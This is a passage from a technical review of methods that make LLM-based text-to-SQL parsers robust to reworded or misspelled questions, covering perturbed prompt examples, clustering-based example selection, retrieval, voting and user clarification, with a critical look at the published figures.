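| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 4.5 → 3.5 | 94.2% → 95.1% |

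Variation fell in five of the six cases. Llama improved most, but its result is the least reliable, because Choi selected the questions on which that model had been inconsistent. Almost any change to the model would disturb the pattern of answers that led to a question being selected, and so make its answers look more consistent. Mistral and Qwen were not used to select the questions, and their consistency improved much less. The comparison is only with the untrained models, so it does not show what the same amount of training on single wordings would have achieved.

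Llama's results in mathematics show the danger of training for consistency alone. Its answers varied less between wordings, but its accuracy was five points lower. A model can be perfectly consistent by giving the same wrong answer to all three wordings, as a text-to-SQL parser might if it left DISTINCT out of every query. Training on paraphrases therefore has to reward the correct result for each wording, not just agreement between them.

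## Defending the parser without training it

An owner who can't or doesn't want to retrain the model can still change its prompt or add steps before and after it. These changes work with any model that accepts text and are easy to undo.

### Perturbed examples in the prompt

Adversarial in-context learning puts perturbed questions into the prompt, each with its correct query. Zhuo and colleagues call these pairs $\mathcal{M}_{adv}$ and add them to the ordinary ones:

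$$y' = \underset{y \in \mathcal{Y}}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; P(y \mid x, \mathcal{M} \cup \mathcal{M}_{adv}, \mathcal{T}; \theta)$$

With a reworded copy of one example, part of the prompt might look like this:

```
-- which state is kalamazoo in
SELECT state_name FROM city WHERE city_name = 'kalamazoo';
-- In which state can I find Kalamazoo?
SELECT state_name FROM city WHERE city_name = 'kalamazoo';
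```

The second pair could show Codex that a capitalised name in a question becomes lower case in the query. Adversarial training can use thousands of such pairs and store what the model learns in $\theta$. A prompt has room for a few dozen at most and leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so the model has to infer the pattern again every time it answers.

For the test, Zhuo and colleagues started with ten examples for GeoQuery and five for Scholar, and added copies perturbed by one method at a time. As a control, they used twice as many clean examples instead. The figures are in percent, and robust accuracy is the average over the seven perturbed test sets:

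| Examples in the prompt | GeoQuery robust | GeoQuery standard | Scholar robust | Scholar standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples only | 77.28 | 74.37 | 53.10 | 23.08 |
| With copies containing typos | 77.32 | 73.62 | 52.75 | 34.99 |
| With rewritten copies | 78.47 | 75.51 | 56.58 | 35.85 |
| Twice as many clean examples | 78.74 | 79.67 | 55.97 | 40.32 |

The other five methods give robust accuracy between the typo and rewriting rows on both benchmarks. On GeoQuery, the rewritten copies added about one point to each measure, which for standard accuracy is two questions out of 182. Doubling the clean examples added more than five points to standard accuracy.

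Zhuo and colleagues state that doubling the clean examples gave higher robust and standard accuracy than adding perturbed copies. In their Scholar results, however, robust accuracy was higher with rewritten copies (56.58%) than with more clean examples (55.97%). This exception means little in practice, because Codex still kept more correct answers with more clean examples (about 71 of 127) than with rewritten copies (about 64 of 113).

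Perturbed copies of any kind, even typos, seem to raise standard accuracy on Scholar by over ten points. But the starting figure, as noted earlier, doesn't fit Scholar's test set, so this gain may not be real. The comparison with the doubled clean examples is safer, and the rewritten copies score 4.5 points lower than those.

The control shows that new clean pairs are the best use of a fixed amount of room in the prompt. It is less informative for someone who has only ten labelled pairs, because the doubled set also contains up to twice as many different queries. For that person, rewritten copies require no new SQL and may add a point. Repeating the ten original pairs word for word would show whether that point comes from the new wording. Zhuo and colleagues publish only averages over the seven test sets, so it is unclear whether rewritten examples help most with rewritten questions.

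### Choosing which examples to show

Zhuo and colleagues then went back to clean examples and varied how they chose them, using 50 for GeoQuery and ten for Scholar. Besides random choice, they tried these methods:

- Low confidence takes the questions for which Codex, working without examples, was least sure of its query.
- Perplexity takes either the most or the least unexpected questions, as scored by GPT-2, an older language model.
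- Clustering sorts the questions into as many groups as the prompt has places, and takes the most central question from each group.

Clustering needs a distance between questions. Zhuo and colleagues tried edit distance, Sentence-BERT vectors and TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight. In its simplest form, the weight of word $t$ in question $q$ is

$$w(t, q) = n_{t,q} \, \ln\frac{m}{m_t}$$

where $n_{t,q}$ is how often the word occurs in the question, $m$ is the number of questions and $m_t$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose the prompt has room for two of these four questions:

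```
1  how long is the ohio river
2  how long is the red river
3  how long is the red river in miles
4  which states border iowa
```

"How", "long", "is", "the" and "river" each occur in three questions and get a weight of ln(4/3), or 0.29. "Red" occurs in two and gets 0.69. Every other word occurs in one and gets 1.39. Each question becomes a list of these weights, with a zero for every word it lacks. K-means assigns each question to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

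The best grouping puts the three river questions together and the fourth question in its own group. The river questions are 1.22, 0.83 and 1.41 from the centre of their group, so the method chooses question 2, the closest, and question 4. Two questions drawn at random would both be river questions half the time.

None of these methods uses the gold queries, so an owner can apply them to a log of users' questions and pay an expert to write SQL only for the selected questions.

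### Lexical diversity and accuracy

To explain why the methods differed, Zhuo and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary of the chosen questions was. One measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. Questions 1 and 2 above have seven distinct words out of twelve, or 58%. The table shows this ratio and the accuracies, all in percent:

| Method | GeoQuery ratio | GeoQuery robust | GeoQuery standard | Scholar ratio | Scholar robust | Scholar standard |
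|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, TF-IDF | 10.26 | 85.10 | 85.64 | 33.11 | 62.61 | 42.97 |
| Clustering, edit distance | 8.47 | 82.40 | 81.32 | 31.40 | 60.68 | 42.19 |
| Clustering, Sentence-BERT | 7.24 | 78.02 | 78.41 | 29.91 | 60.24 | 41.49 |
| Low confidence | 7.68 | 78.77 | 74.73 | 28.18 | 55.31 | 37.99 |
| Random | 6.44 | 73.22 | 74.18 | 25.67 | 55.97 | 36.91 |
| Most unexpected | 5.94 | 70.36 | 73.14 | 21.15 | 53.97 | 35.93 |
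| Least unexpected | 3.22 | 50.82 | 70.76 | 14.17 | 47.18 | 34.89 |

TF-IDF clustering did best on every measure. The methods rank in the same order by diversity as by accuracy, except for at most one swapped neighbouring pair in each comparison. Zhuo and colleagues infer that greater lexical diversity leads to better accuracy.

But this is a correlation across seven methods, and varied questions usually need varied queries. In the example above, clustering chose a question about length and one about borders, which need different SQL. The earlier test with rewritten copies nearly separates the effect of varied wording from that of varied queries, because the copies added new wording without new queries. They raised the GeoQuery score by about a point, much less than new pairs did, which suggests that the variety of queries matters more.

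The ratios are oddly low. If the 50 GeoQuery questions average eight words, they contain 400 words in total, and a ratio of 3.22% would mean only 13 distinct words. Even the most varied set would have only 41 distinct words. Fifty questions that name different states, cities and rivers should have more, so Zhuo and colleagues may have calculated the ratio over some other text.

### One random draw against another

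The measured gain from clustering depends on which random draw it is compared with. In this comparison, 50 random GeoQuery examples gave 73.22% robust and 74.18% standard accuracy. In the same study's earlier experiment, another 50 random examples gave 83.22% and 84.62%. TF-IDF clustering leads the first draw by about 12 points in robust accuracy and 11 in standard accuracy, but leads the second by only two points and one point. The leads in standard accuracy amount to about 21 questions over the first draw and two over the second. On Scholar, clustering leads one draw by 6.1 points in standard accuracy and the other by 2.7.

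Accuracy on reworded questions is inconclusive because the published average is the same for both GeoQuery draws and conflicts with the stronger draw's other two figures. If those two figures are right, clustering beats the stronger draw by at most about seven points.

Two random draws give a poor estimate of how much results vary between draws, but a gap of ten points suggests a standard deviation of about seven. With that much variation, the best of seven equally good methods would beat their average by about ten points through luck alone, so the result on GeoQuery by itself is unremarkable.

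The better evidence is that all seven methods rank in the same order by standard accuracy on both benchmarks. Two random orderings would match only once in 5,040. Some luck was probably still involved, since the scores for low-confidence and random selection differ by only one question on GeoQuery. Clustering probably helps, but measuring by how much would take perhaps twenty random draws and as many clustering runs from different starting points.

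An owner can try several sets of examples on development questions and keep the best one, without explaining why accuracy varies between draws. The reported accuracy should come from different questions, since the best set's development score will be partly due to luck.

### Examples that resemble the question

Instead of a fixed set, a program can retrieve the labelled pairs most similar to each new question. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?*, measured what this and other additions gain and cost on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. Their starting point was a prompt with no examples and a single generated query. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

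| Addition | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | +0.33 | −0.26 | +0.59 | +1.30 | 12–23% |
| Similar examples, names masked | +0.91 | +0.52 | +1.44 | +2.41 | 31–58% |
| Rewriting the query after an error or empty result | +4.89 | +1.83 | +2.48 | +2.02 | 6–20% |
| Vote among five queries | +1.44 | +0.85 | +0.85 | +1.30 | about 400% |

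Masking replaces names from the database with a placeholder before the program compares questions. This makes the closest match to "how long is the ohio river" more likely to be another question about length, whereas without masking it may be another question about Ohio. TF-IDF clustering can also group questions by shared names, since it gives rare names the most weight.

These gains are far smaller than the 27 points Codex gained on GeoQuery from 50 examples, probably because the GeoQuery examples came from the database under test. The BIRD examples came from other databases, so the model could not learn the tested database's conventions from them. The BIRD figures also compare similar examples with no examples, so they don't show what choosing similar examples adds over choosing them at random.

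Retrieved examples can also mislead the model. *DCG-SQL* (2025), which retrieves examples using both the question and the schema, notes that models tend to follow the patterns in their examples. An example that resembles the question but needs a different query may therefore cause an error. Rewording a question may also change which examples are retrieved, a possibility Lin and colleagues did not test.

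When no labelled pairs are available, the model can write its own. *SAFE-SQL* (2025) prompts a model for ten questions similar to the user's, each with a query and the reasoning behind it. This requires an extra call with a long output. It also doesn't correct misreadings, because a model that misreads the question will probably repeat the mistake in its examples.

### Rewriting the question before parsing

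If a parser handles some wordings badly, another model could rephrase the question before it is parsed. Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SQLSpace*, using two small coding models on BIRD. GPT-4o checked each question for 121 features, such as vague language. When a classifier predicted from these features that the parser would fail, GPT-4o rewrote the question to address the feature most closely associated with failure.

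One rewrite raised code-gemma-7b's accuracy from 31.2% to 31.9%, or about eleven questions, and deepseek-coder-7b's from 23.5% to 24.3%. With three rewrites, accuracy rose to 37.7% and 30.8%, counting a question as correct if any of the three attempts succeeded. These last two figures are upper limits, because a user would not know which attempt to trust.

The classifier was a weak part of the defense. Its predictions of whether the parser would fail were right 66.4% of the time for one model and 69.9% for the other. The parsers failed on 68.8% and 76.5% of questions, respectively, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate.

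Judging the features took 121 calls to GPT-4o and 10–15 seconds per question. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 43.7% on BIRD when it wrote the SQL itself, so using it as the parser would have been cheaper and more accurate. Srikanth and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept in which GPT-4o stands in for a user who rewords a question after a warning. They used BIRD's original questions, so the results don't show whether rewriting undoes the harm of a bad paraphrase.

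A rewriter can also change the meaning of a question. Safarzadeh and colleagues' SQL2NL method limits this by working from the gold query, which is unavailable for a new user question. Simple mechanical changes, such as matching a misspelled name to the nearest one in the database, carry less risk than rewriting the whole sentence.

### Voting over several answers

In voting, the model writes several queries, and a program runs them all and picks the most common result. Lin and colleagues had each model write five queries for the same wording. Voting scored between 0.85 and 1.44 points higher than taking the first of the five, and used about five times as much computation as a single query. Always choosing the best of the five would have gained between four and seven points, so voting achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

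The same procedure could use five wordings of a question instead of five attempts at one wording. If three wordings of the Missouri question return the right population, one returns nothing because its query searches for "Missouri", and one returns the area, the vote gives the right answer. A search found no published test of this on text-to-SQL. It would require five queries plus the rewording. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* shows that some wordings often succeed where others fail, but *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* cautions that repeated attempts are no practical substitute for getting the answer right the first time.

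A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose each wording of a question independently has a chance $p$ of leading to the right answer, and all wrong answers agree with one another. The chance that at least three of five are right is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}p^i(1-p)^{5-i}$$

At $p = 0.7$ this is 84%, but at $p = 0.3$ it is only 16%. Voting therefore makes the parser more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. The loss would be smaller if the wrong answers differed from one another. They would tend to agree, however, if the rewriter turned a request for a list into a request for a count in every wording.

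Voting by results can also hide a disagreement. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) took 1,206 pairs of queries that represent different readings of an ambiguous question but return the same result on the current data. After they swapped two values in one column, 424 of the pairs returned different results. A vote would have counted the two queries in each pair as agreeing, although the user may have meant only one of the readings.

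### Asking the user

When a question has two reasonable readings, voting can't reveal which one the user meant. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a request for "the average rental price per day". If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the films' daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50.

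A test of four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, used 204 requests that could be read in two ways. Where a model could compute both readings when asked for each separately, it returned both for the ambiguous request only 15–58% of the time. In robustness tests, rewording a request can switch a model from one valid reading to the other, and the test will count that as an error. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, accepting either one raised the models' accuracy from 25% to 57%.

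Asking the user about every uncertain point wastes their time. In simulated sales queries with four uncertain points each, Liang and colleagues found that 79% of the questions were irrelevant to the answer. Returning the result of a single query without asking was wrong in 580 of 1,920 cases. Their program instead runs candidate queries and asks about a point only if changing that point alone changes the result. Its fastest version asked 0.84 questions per request on average and was always right. But the simulated user always answered truthfully, and the right reading was always among the candidates.

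If several questions would help, the program can ask the most informative one first, as *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) proposes. When each candidate query implies a definite reply, the expected gain in bits is

$$-\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of reply $a$. A question whose two replies are equally likely gains one bit, while one with a 90% likely reply gains 0.47. The same work warns that real users may reply wrongly or ambiguously.

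*BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a benchmark for parsers that can ask questions, distinguishes unclear intent, such as what age counts as "elderly", from technical choices, such as how to handle missing values. Most users can answer questions about their intent. Technical choices are harder for them, so the parser should probably follow a stated convention instead of asking.

A parser can also show both answers with a short explanation of each. Xu and colleagues tested a method that decides whether a request is open to more than one reading and then answers each reading in a separate call. It needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking the user first, again with a simulated user who always recognised the right reading. The method uses an extra call to decide and one call for each reading.

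How a system adds the user's choice to the question also matters. *AmbiSQL* (2025) rewrites the question to include the user's replies. Xu and colleagues found that such rewriting can alter a formula or drop a column. When they left the request unchanged and added the choice as one clause, the share of readings that the models computed correctly rose by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

Clarification does little to fix most of the failures in the Codex study. QuillBot's Missouri question is clear, so there is nothing to ask the user. Even when a question is ambiguous, the model may still get it wrong after clarification. To study clarification alone, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) removed benchmark questions that the model still got wrong after a simulated user had resolved every marked ambiguity.

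### An order of steps

For someone who runs a parser like the one for GeoQuery, the evidence suggests starting with what is cheap and hard to get wrong:

1. Collect real questions, write gold queries for them and add paraphrases that an expert has checked. Set some aside for development and keep the rest for testing.
2. Make name matching ignore capital letters, and compare unknown names with the values in the database. If someone types "missuori", the program can suggest Missouri before the model writes any SQL.
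3. Run each query and let the model rewrite it once after an error or an empty result. This was the only addition that Lin and colleagues found to help all four models at a consistently low cost. It can't catch a wrong query that returns a plausible answer, and it may spoil a query whose correct result is empty.
4. Fill the prompt with clean pairs from the same database. Cluster the logged questions with names masked, have an expert write SQL for the central ones, and compare the result with several random sets on the development questions. Add rewritten copies only if there is room left and no budget for new pairs.
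5. If the labelled pairs no longer fit in the prompt, retrieve the most similar ones for each question, again with names masked.
6. When two readings give different results, show both or ask. Add the user's choice to the original question as a clause.
7. Consider voting over several wordings only if the parser still loses many paraphrases and the answers are worth five times the cost. Leave rewriting by another model until last, and first check whether that model would do better as the parser.

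Lin and colleagues tested a similar sequence on five more models. Rewriting failed queries added 1.2 to 2.6 points. The full set of steps added 4.0 to 7.6 points at roughly twice the original cost. Besides rewriting, it included masked retrieval, a draft query to identify the relevant tables and columns, and written reasoning for models that don't reason by default. They used ordinary BIRD questions, so the parser's owner should rerun both the original and the reworded questions after each step.

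Small gains will be hard to confirm. If a step changes the outcome for 10% of questions, detecting a net gain of five points with 80% probability takes about 310 questions, and detecting a gain of two points takes nearly 2,000. GeoQuery has only 182 test questions, so the owner would have to choose most of the steps that need few resources on published evidence, and test only those that need many or could do harm.
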